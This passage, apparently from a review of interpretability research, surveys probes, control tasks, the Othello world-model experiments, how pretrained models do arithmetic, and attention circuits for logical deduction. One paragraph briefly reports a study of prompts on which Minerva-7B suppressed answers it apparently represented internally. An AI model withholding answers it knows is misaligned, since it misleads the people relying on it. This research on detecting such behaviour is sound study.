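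To show when each step happens, the probe was given attention from the first layer, then from the first two, and so on. In GPT-2, the first-stage score was high within a few layers, but the second-stage score stayed low until layer 10 of 12. In LLaMA, the first-stage score levelled off at layer 2, while the second-stage score kept rising until the middle layers. So both models seem to select statements first and combine them later. A harder version of the number task, with 64 numbers, supports this order, since the second-stage score fell to zero at about k = 20 while the first-stage score stayed above 0.30.

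Across 2,048 random samples of ProofWriter problems, LLaMA's accuracy also correlated with the probe's scores, at 0.71 for the second stage but only 0.27 for the first. Hou and colleagues then negated one irrelevant statement in each problem. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the second-stage score was below 0.7, and rose by around 4% where it was high. These correlations don't show that following the tree makes the model accurate, because easy problems might produce both clearer attention patterns and more reliable answers.

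Hou and colleagues ran a causal test only on GPT-2. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most narrowly on numbers of a particular rank greatly reduced accuracy, while removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions made little difference. They conclude that GPT-2 reasons by following the tree. The test shows that the rank-sensitive heads matter, but removing a head removes everything it does, so the result would also fit other algorithms that rely on rank.

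### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, written as lists of squares such as "A4". The model received no rules and no picture of the board, but its top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games, since the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

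One obvious way to predict legal moves is to track the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network, so training had made little difference to what a linear probe could read. A probe with one hidden layer had an error of 1.7% on the trained model and about 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

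Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, instead of black or white. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% with the black and white labels.

The colour of a disc depends on whether it belongs to the current player and whether that player is black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. This is an exclusive-or, which a linear classifier can't compute from two separate directions, but a probe with a hidden layer can. Empty squares are labelled the same whether discs are classed as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of each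 disc would score about 76%, close to what the linear probe achieved.

A researcher who had used only linear probes, and trained them only to predict each piece's colour, might have concluded that the model did not represent the board. Nanda and colleagues warn that a model may not use the distinctions that seem sensible to a person. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" suit the task better than colours, since the same rules apply to both players.

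Both teams then tested whether the model uses the board to choose its moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. They counted each legal move the model missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that could never arise in legal play.

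Nanda and colleagues needed only to add the probe's own direction to the residual stream at each layer:

new activation = old activation + α · direction

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. Pushing a square from "yours" to "mine" gave 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention, and pushing an occupied square towards "empty" gave 0.02, compared with 2.73. The probe's directions therefore influence the moves as expected from their labels.

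### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how far a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, which it kept in every sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

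selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, and the probe still scored 97.2% on the real task.

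Selectivity can also change how layers compare, which matters for studies that infer the order of reasoning steps from differences between layers. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which a probe can use as a clue to its part of speech. For arithmetic, a similar control would give each pair of numbers a fixed random "sum" and test whether the probe learns these as easily as the real sums.

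*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations hold no information about random tags, because the tags depend on the word and activations usually carry information about the word.

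*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which also accounts for how hard the labels are to extract. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, interprets low selectivity cautiously, as meaning that researchers cannot tell whether the probe has found the real property.

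### Intervening along the probe's direction

Even a perfectly selective probe can decode information that has no effect on the answer. Researchers test for this by editing the activations along the probe's direction, as in the Othello experiments, but these edits do not always change the answer.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B suppressed the true answer. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed the output on only three prompts and never restored the true answer. Removing the direction for the false answer restored the true answer on 11. The probe's direction helped distinguish the cases but gave almost no control over what the model wrote.

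An intervention can fail even when the model uses the information, since the model may hold a second copy in another direction. The result also depends on the strength and location of the change. In the Othello model, Nanda and colleagues had to intervene at several layers before the predictions changed, possibly because later layers could still get the original board state from earlier layers.

### Controls in recent studies of reasoning

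Among recent studies, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks most thoroughly. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of thought will recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position.

One of its controls gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this second control, so they detect something beyond position. The average margin in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, is 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

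In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), researchers ask a model whether one thing causes another, then repeat the question with cause and effect swapped. They use a linear probe to read the causal direction from the model's activations, and a control with shuffled labels to test how much the probe can learn from noise. They also remove the relevant activation directions or swap the values along them to find out what those directions do in the model.

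*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) probes Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT on maths and general reasoning questions after altering a step in its chain of thought. The probes predict whether the model will bypass the change or carry the error forward. All versions of a question are kept together in either the training or the test data, so a probe cannot gain by recognising the question. On samples with equal class sizes, the probes were 13 to 29 percentage points better than always guessing the most common class. These checks address leakage and class imbalance, but not the problem that control tasks address.

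In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), the model reasons through a series of internal vectors instead of written words. Linear probes could decode the intermediate value of a two-step polynomial problem from vectors throughout the series, and the logit lens gave a consistent result. This agreement is useful because the logit lens, unlike a probe, is not trained, so it cannot have learned the task itself.

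### What probes can locate

Probes are best suited to finding the layer or step at which a chosen quantity becomes readable. They can also help predict whether an answer will be correct, even if the model does not rely on the same information. Showing that the model uses the quantity requires an intervention.

The order in which quantities become readable across layers can be hard to interpret. If the Othello model always worked out the board and then the legal moves, the board should become readable first. From about the middle of the game, however, Nanda and colleagues often found that the model's predictions included all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe read every square correctly. This remained true when the probe had to read only 90% of the squares correctly, or only those needed to make the moves legal. But changing the model's representation of the board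 in the second half of the game changed its predicted moves, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for the task, including a simpler one that works when few squares are empty, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it with the board later.

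## How pretrained models do arithmetic

Arithmetic suits activation patching because changing one number in the problem gives a matched prompt with a different exact answer. Many models also treat each number up to several hundred as a single token, so they predict the whole answer in one step. Most studies stay within that range and use only problems the model gets right.

### Where the calculation happens

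In an early study, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) found that attention carries the relevant parts of the problem to the last position, where MLPs generate the answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied greater-than comparisons in GPT-2 small, including what the MLPs contribute, in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Knowing that the late MLPs matter doesn't explain how they compute a sum from two operands.

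Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found the same overall structure in four models, including Llama 3 8B. They patched activations from a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", into "226 − 68 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

effect = ½ · [(new P(38) − old P(38)) / old P(38) + (old P(158) − new P(158)) / new P(158)]

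If a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is ½ · (2 + 1) = 1.5. The first MLP mattered at the positions of the operands and the operator. A few attention heads each copied information from one of those positions to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model had a strong effect. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations.

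In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used the logit lens to track the answer through the layers of GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model. Number tokens began to gain probability around layer 9 of 44. The right answer became the top candidate around layers 32 to 34 on sums up to 99, but it did so only in the last layer on larger sums.

Baeumel and colleagues also looked for the operands. The first operand was the top candidate after some attention layer in 49% of the sums and the second in 45%, but in 64% of cases one appeared without the other. They suggest that the model works like a function, with one operand as an explicit argument and the other in a more implicit form that the model gradually turns into the result. However, the second operand may have reached the last position in a format that the logit lens cannot decode, which later findings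 about how models represent numbers make plausible.

### Magnitudes and remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, with prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". The model got 99.74% of unseen sums right. Between layers 20 and 30, its provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

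The researchers then calculated how much the output of each attention layer and MLP raised or lowered the score of every number token. Some outputs raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer, while others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by some number. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers when the answer was 108.

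Fourier analysis splits these scores into waves. A wave with a period of 2 can peak at every even number, and one with a period of 10 can peak at every number ending in 8. Waves with long periods can only indicate the rough size of the answer. Zhou and colleagues counted waves with periods of about 10 or less as high-frequency, and the strongest of these had periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

For 15 + 93, the slow waves might favour the numbers from 100 to 116. Within that range, a wave with a period of 5 favours 103, 108 and 113, and a wave with a period of 2 favours the even numbers. Only 108 gets support from all of them. The slow waves don't have to peak exactly at 108, because the fast waves separate it from its neighbours; they only have to rule out more distant numbers that the fast waves also favour, such as 118.

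To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the outputs of all attention layers, all MLPs or both:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High-frequency | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing low-frequency waves from the MLPs left answers off by 10, 50 or 100, but usually with the right last digit. Removing high-frequency waves from attention left them off by less than 6. These errors fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly works out remainders. But the MLPs must also supply some information about remainders, since removing the high-frequency waves from both MLPs and attention did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

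The paper's main results describe a fine-tuned model, despite its title. When Baeumel and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL without fine-tuning, it got 8% of small sums right and none of the larger ones. The high-frequency waves seem to come from pretraining, because they are already present in the model's number embeddings, the vectors it looks up for number tokens. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on the same sums, it did not develop these waves and was often off by one. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it pretrained embeddings and kept these fixed. They also found waves with the same periods in the pretrained models GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with four worked examples instead of fine-tuning.

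### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the operands themselves. They found that the activation for a number a is close to

activation(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here C is a matrix fitted by regression. The first term places the numbers along a line, and each cosine and sine pair places them around a circle, with one full turn every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

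On the helix, models can add by combining angles, as in the clock algorithm of small networks trained on modular addition. For 15 + 93, the calculation is:

| Period | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Sum | What the sum gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | Remainder 3 on division by 5 |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | Last digit 8 |
| 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 28.8° | Last two digits 08 |

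The circles alone cannot distinguish 108 from 8, because the two differ by a full turn of every circle. The line can.

To find out whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix value for a into a sum with a different first operand and measured how much the score of the right answer to a + b rose. They compared this with patching in the real activation and with a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The baseline had the same number of dimensions as the helix, nine. These are the largest effects at any layer of GPT-J:

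| Task | Real activation | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Remainder of a on division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solving x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix beats PCA on addition, subtraction and remainders but does worse on the other three tasks. The last of these needs no calculation, since x is just a, yet the helix recovers only about two thirds of the effect of the real activation. Activations for numbers therefore seem to contain something that the helix leaves out. The evidence is stronger for addition. Removing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data.

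In GPT-J, the researchers traced addition through four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the answer tokens.

The third step is the least certain. The outputs of these MLPs increasingly resemble a helix for a + b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that produces it. They suspect the models use trigonometric identities, though they acknowledge that the pizza algorithm shows there are other ways to combine two points on a circle. The helix for a + b also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

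"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that models represent numbers on circles because representing them on a line would require extreme precision. A line fit GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% of these sums right.

### A bag of heuristics

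Nikankin and colleagues started from individual neurons instead. For Llama 3 8B, they patched the MLP neurons at the last position one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. They then plotted the activation of each of these neurons for every pair of operands. Many responded to a simple pattern:

- **Range:** an operand or the result falls within an interval.
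- **Modulo:** an operand or the result leaves a particular remainder, for example because it is even.
- **Digit pattern:** an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places.
- **Identical operands:** the two operands are equal.
- **Multiple results:** the answer to a division is one of a small set of numbers.

One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Neurons that respond to a single operand often produce features for later layers instead of directly raising the scores of possible answers.

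For 15 + 93, one neuron might raise the scores of numbers between 100 and 120, another might raise the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third, which responds to two odd operands, might raise the scores of even numbers. Each has only a small effect, but all three raise the score of 108, the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order. They distinguish it from both a general algorithm and memorisation of individual sums.

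The researchers assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts that fit the heuristic exceeded 0.6. This classified 91% of the top neurons. To test the labels, they switched off all the neurons assigned to one heuristic. Accuracy on the prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from heuristics that do not apply. The labels therefore predict which problems a neuron matters for, although the researchers chose the categories by eye.

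The heuristics do not seem to replace an earlier method. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every Pythia-6.9B training checkpoint tested, starting with the first that could do arithmetic well.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Some of the heuristics may be the helix mechanism described at the level of single neurons. The helix account describes how numbers are represented, and the heuristics account describes what individual neurons do. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 for a + b would respond to results with a particular last digit, and one that reads the line could respond to a range of results. In GPT-J, the inputs to the most important neurons were periodic, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these inputs with values from a formula based on the helix, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance.

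Zhou and colleagues' finding that attention calculates remainders appears to conflict with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that it mostly moves operands. Part of the difference may arise because Zhou and colleagues measured what each layer contributes to the final scores, which does not show where the model first calculated the information. In GPT-J, for example, a few late attention heads pass the finished helix for a + b from earlier MLPs to the output. By this measure, such heads would seem to calculate remainders even if the MLPs had already done so. The two studies also used different models, one of them fine-tuned.

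The accounts disagree more substantially about whether the model represents the sum before it chooses an answer. In the clock account, the middle MLPs build a single representation of a + b, which later neurons read. If the heuristics are independent, many neurons should instead compute their own patterns from the operands. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism, which also covers subtraction, multiplication and division.

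Researchers could separate these possibilities by running a model on "15 + 93 =" and, after the middle MLPs have finished, replacing only the helix for a + b with the helix for 131, leaving the information about 15 and 93 in place. If later neurons read the shared sum, neurons for results around 131 should become active instead of those for results around 108, and the answer should become 131. If they work from the operands, many should still promote 108. The reverse test would replace the operands with 40 and 68, which also add up to 108, and leave the helix for the sum unchanged. The clock account predicts that this late change would make little difference.

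Kantamneni and Tegmark nearly ran the first test. They patched helices for a + b into the last position, which preserved much of the information GPT-J needs. However, they measured the effect on the answer's score and did not check which of Nikankin and colleagues' neurons responded to the patch. Llama 3 would be a good model for the experiment because its neurons show patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find in GPT-J.

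### Errors that the accounts leave unexplained

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The helix explains why errors of this size are common. If the four circles counted equally, 108, the correct answer to 15 + 93, would score 4, while 98 and 118 would score 3.81, and 107 and 109 would score only 1.12. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units added up to more than 10. They now suspect the step that turns the helix into an answer. The helix does not explain why the model gets one sum wrong and a similar one right.

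The bag of heuristics explains wrong answers little better. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that the incorrect ones had more relevant neurons on average, although they had expected fewer. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower when the model answered incorrectly.

Carrying does cause errors on longer sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to work out each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

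carry potential = (sum of next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the digit is 5 + 1 = 6, as in the correct answer, 651. If the potential were 0.99, a small error in the estimate could push it above 1 and make the digit one too high.

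In two-dimensional maps of the final layer's activations, errors clustered in the areas between neighbouring digits, and the carry potential increased smoothly along paths from one digit to the next. Probes could recover both the correct digit and the wrong one that the model wrote from the same activation. This account covers a kind of error that the helix study did not find in GPT-J, which produces each answer as a single token. It also assumes that the model usually adds the digits within each column correctly, which Wen and colleagues tested separately.

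### Longer numbers and more operations

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-2-2B uses the same method to add numbers of different lengths. They patched its attention heads on sums covering all 64 combinations of one- to eight-digit operands and compared which heads mattered. The patterns fell into three groups: sums whose operands have the same number of digits, sums with a one-digit operand, and the rest. For one-digit plus one-digit sums, the model used a circuit unlike any other, which the researchers suspect retrieves memorised answers.

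Sun and colleagues interpret the groups as different algorithms and suggest that switching between them may contribute to the model's poor accuracy on long numbers. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, does not establish that the algorithms differ. They patched only attention heads because they assumed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts, but the other studies found that MLPs do most of the calculation. The same MLP mechanism could receive its input from different heads when the digits are in different positions.

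*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala, et al., 2025) examined whether Llama 3.2 3B calculates an intermediate result when it solves expressions with two operations, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". On the 4,401 expressions that the model solved, the logit lens showed the intermediate result (here 9) as the top candidate 63.6% of the time, in layers 16 to 27. It always became the top candidate after an MLP, not after attention. A linear probe could read the intermediate result from almost the first layer, but when that result was a sum, the probe may have done the addition itself.

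They also tried to change the order of operations. In "3 + 4 * 5 =", they swapped selected dimensions between the activations of "+" and "*" and checked whether the model answered 35, the result of adding first, instead of 23. The target is well chosen because a model that had confused the two symbols would calculate 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. The swap worked in several examples, but the researchers do not report how often it worked overall, and they chose the dimensions for their effect on the model's score for 35. The result suggests that the order can be changed at the operator symbols, but it does not show that the model normally determines the order there.

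Baeumel and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX-20B additions and subtractions with three operands, and it got at most 12% right. In 62% of cases, the logit lens showed at most one operand at the last position. They suggest that the model fails because too little information about the problem reaches that position, although the lens may again have failed to detect operands in another format.

### Word problems

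These studies reveal little about word problems, in which a model must first work out from a text which numbers to use and what to do with them. Baeumel and colleagues call word problems an open question. The most direct evidence comes from *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), which tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and one-step word problems. It used attribution patching to select 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then ranked them by patching them directly. The most important neurons overlapped between the three formats, and switching off the shared ones impaired the models much more than switching off random neurons.

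On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B belonged to exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, although the types usually overlapped.

Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right as word problems but wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. But the copied activations come from the layers where the model produces the answer, so copying them may just transfer an answer the successful run had already computed. They also describe in detail only transfers that repair symbolic problems, not word problems.

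Understanding the text seems to need other components. Naganna and colleagues cite Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), who found a small set of attention connections that carries operands to the last position in direct arithmetic but fails on word problems and code. They also cite Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), who found that models first form an abstract representation of the required operation that doesn't change with the wording, and then do the calculation. The overlap that Naganna and colleagues report concerns only the calculation stage, and they leave multi-step problems to future work.

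## How pretrained models carry out logical deduction

Matched prompts are harder to write for logic than for arithmetic. A model can often solve very simple logic problems by copying part of the text, while realistic problems vary in so many ways that no small edit isolates a single step. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) designed a problem between these extremes. It gives two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts, such as "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true", then asks for the truth value of either C or E.

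The models first read four or six solved examples, which show them how to answer with a short proof that states the relevant fact ("A is true"), then the rule, then the conclusion. Hong and colleagues analysed the moment before a model writes the first word of the proof. To write "A", the model has to find the rule about C, check the facts about A and B, and choose the true one, all without written steps. Whenever the models got an "or" problem wrong, the first word was already wrong, for instance "B".

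Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote the correct proof for about 83% of "or" problems and Mistral-7B for about 70%. Mistral got 96% right when the question was about E, so its difficulty was with the "or" rule. Both models did worse with "and", and the researchers studied them on "or" alone. The larger Gemma-2-27B scored 86% on the full problem, with both operators, although an appendix to the paper calls its accuracy nearly perfect.

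### Changing the question to expose the circuit

If the question asks about E instead of C and the rest of the prompt stays the same, the first word of the proof should change from "A" to "D". Hong and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on the question about C, replaced one attention head's output with its output on the question about E, and used a normalised patching score to measure how far the logit difference moved from "A" towards "D". Only a small set of heads had a clear effect.

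They then patched separate parts of those heads. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, attends most to the positions that match best, and copies their value vectors. If replacing the query vector changes the answer, the question affects where the head attends. If only replacing the value vectors changes the answer, the head attends to the same place regardless of the question and copies the information there.

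This revealed four groups of heads:

1. Locating heads work at the position of the letter in the question, here C. They attend to the C at the end of "A or B implies C", which brings information about that rule to the question.
2. Moving heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model will write its answer. They are the only group in which the values matter and the queries do not.
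3. Fact-processing heads attend from the end of the prompt to the relevant fact, "A is true".
4. Decision heads attend to the letter A itself and promote it as the next word.

| Group in Gemma-2-9B | Heads | Layers | Attention of a typical head | Score without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | 4 | 19–23 | Over 85% on the conclusion of the right rule | −0.97 |
| Moving | 3 | 20–24 | About 50% on the letter in the question | −0.40 |
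| Fact-processing | 4 | 24–26 | About 60% on the right fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | 2 | 28–30 | About 80% on the right letter | −1.11 |

The attention figures exclude the solved examples, and the figure for decision heads covers only problems that the model got right. The last column comes from the sufficiency test described below.

The model works back from the question to the rule and then to the facts, much as the small tree-searching transformer works back from its goal. The model later reuses the locating and decision heads when it writes out the rule in its proof.

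### How much the 13 heads explain

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Hong and colleagues asked about C but froze every head outside the circuit to its output on the question about E. With all heads frozen, including those in the circuit, the model favoured "D" as strongly as it normally favours "A", which gives a score of −1. Unfreezing the circuit's 13 heads raised the score to 0.94, close to the normal value of 1. Keeping the fact-processing heads frozen lowered it to 0.17, and keeping any other group frozen made the model favour "D" again. The equivalent circuit in Mistral scored 0.98.

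These scores cover only part of the computation. The two prompts are identical up to the letter in the question, so everything the model worked out while reading the rules and facts stayed in place. The MLPs were also not frozen. Patching each one had little effect, with scores mostly below 0.1, whereas in arithmetic MLPs do most of the calculation. But each MLP could score low if many of them share a step, and the researchers did not test the 13 heads with the MLPs frozen.

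Two further experiments tested what the heads do. In the first, the researchers swapped the order of the rules, which leaves the answer the same, and patched in keys from the swapped prompt. These keys should direct the locating heads to the wrong rule. The patch weakened the model's preference for the right answer, and the keys with the strongest effects were mostly those that the locating heads use. In the second, the researchers made A false and B true, so that the first word should change from "A" to "B". Among the keys in the facts, only those of fact-processing heads had a large effect in Mistral. The decision heads seem to depend on these earlier heads for the truth values.

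Hong and colleagues call the reasoning lazy because the circuit becomes active mainly after the model has read the question. But changing the question cannot reveal work that the model did before reading it. The experiment with truth values is better evidence of laziness, since it shows that attention heads at the end of the prompt still read the values from the facts.

Gemma-2-27B has the same four groups of heads, but some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of going through the decision heads. It also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". If A is true and B is false, the proof should start with "A" for an "or" rule and "B" for an "and" rule. These heads had a strong effect when the researchers changed one operator to the other. The analysis of this model is less complete because running it takes a lot of compute.

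### Three-layer models trained on the same task

The researchers also trained small transformers only on a longer version of the problem. The smallest to reach 100% accuracy had three layers, with three attention heads each and no MLPs. It solved the problem differently from the pretrained models, with less separation between the steps.

The second layer writes a signal into the residual stream at the letter in the question. The signal's sign depends on whether the question concerns the simple chain of rules or the chain with an "and" or "or". For the simple chain, the answer is already present at that point (a linear classifier can read it with over 97% accuracy), so the third layer only has to pass it on. For the other chain, the first two layers produce a partial answer, which is a true variable if the operator is "or" and a false one if it is "and". The third layer locates the two variables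 at the start of the chain and uses them with the partial answer to select the right one.

When the researchers subtracted the average signal on 500 questions about the simple chain, the model consistently started the proof for the other chain. Adding the signal to questions about the "and" or "or" chain shifted over 95% of the third layer's attention to the letter in the question, but more than 90% of the time the model failed to give the simple chain's answer. The signal therefore controls where the third layer attends, but the model can give the answer only if it is also present at that position.

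Based on these small models, Hong and colleagues had expected less separation between steps in the large models too. Size may explain part of the difference, since a model with three attention layers cannot run four groups of heads one after another.

### Syllogisms and the repeated term

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a middle term. For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model from 2019, completes "Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. The model was correct on 67% of problems, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two letters.

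The researchers used two kinds of corrupted prompt. Middle-term corruption changes "All A are B. All B are C." to "All A are B. All D are C." The premises no longer connect, so B becomes a better completion than C. Patching in activations from the intact syllogism shows which components respond to the connection. All-term corruption replaces every letter but keeps the structure, which helps identify the heads that carry particular letters to the end of the prompt.

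The circuit works like error correction. The prompt ends with "all A are", a phrase that also appears at the start, followed by B. A few heads in layers 9 to 12 copy that B, which pulls the model towards repeating the first premise. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. At the position of C, a head in layer 11 uses their output and attends to the second B, then writes information that lowers B's score. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt, and the prediction shifts from B to C.

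The logit lens showed that the layer-11 head lowers the score of whichever letter it attends to, so this effect is not specific to the letter B. On average, the head places only 15% of its attention on the second B, though that is more than on any other token.

Replacing the outputs of the circuit's heads with their averages reduced the model's performance, while keeping those heads intact and averaging all the others restored it completely. Both results also held with numbers instead of letters, and with "each … is" instead of "all … are".

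They then tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever their terms. These are seven of them:

| Premises | Conclusion | Accuracy | Circuit necessary | Circuit sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| All B are A. Some B are C. | Some A are C. | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| All B are A. Some C are B. | Some A are C. | 68% | Yes | Yes |
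| All A are B. All B are C. | All A are C. | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| All A are B. No B are C. | No A are C. | 59% | Yes | No |
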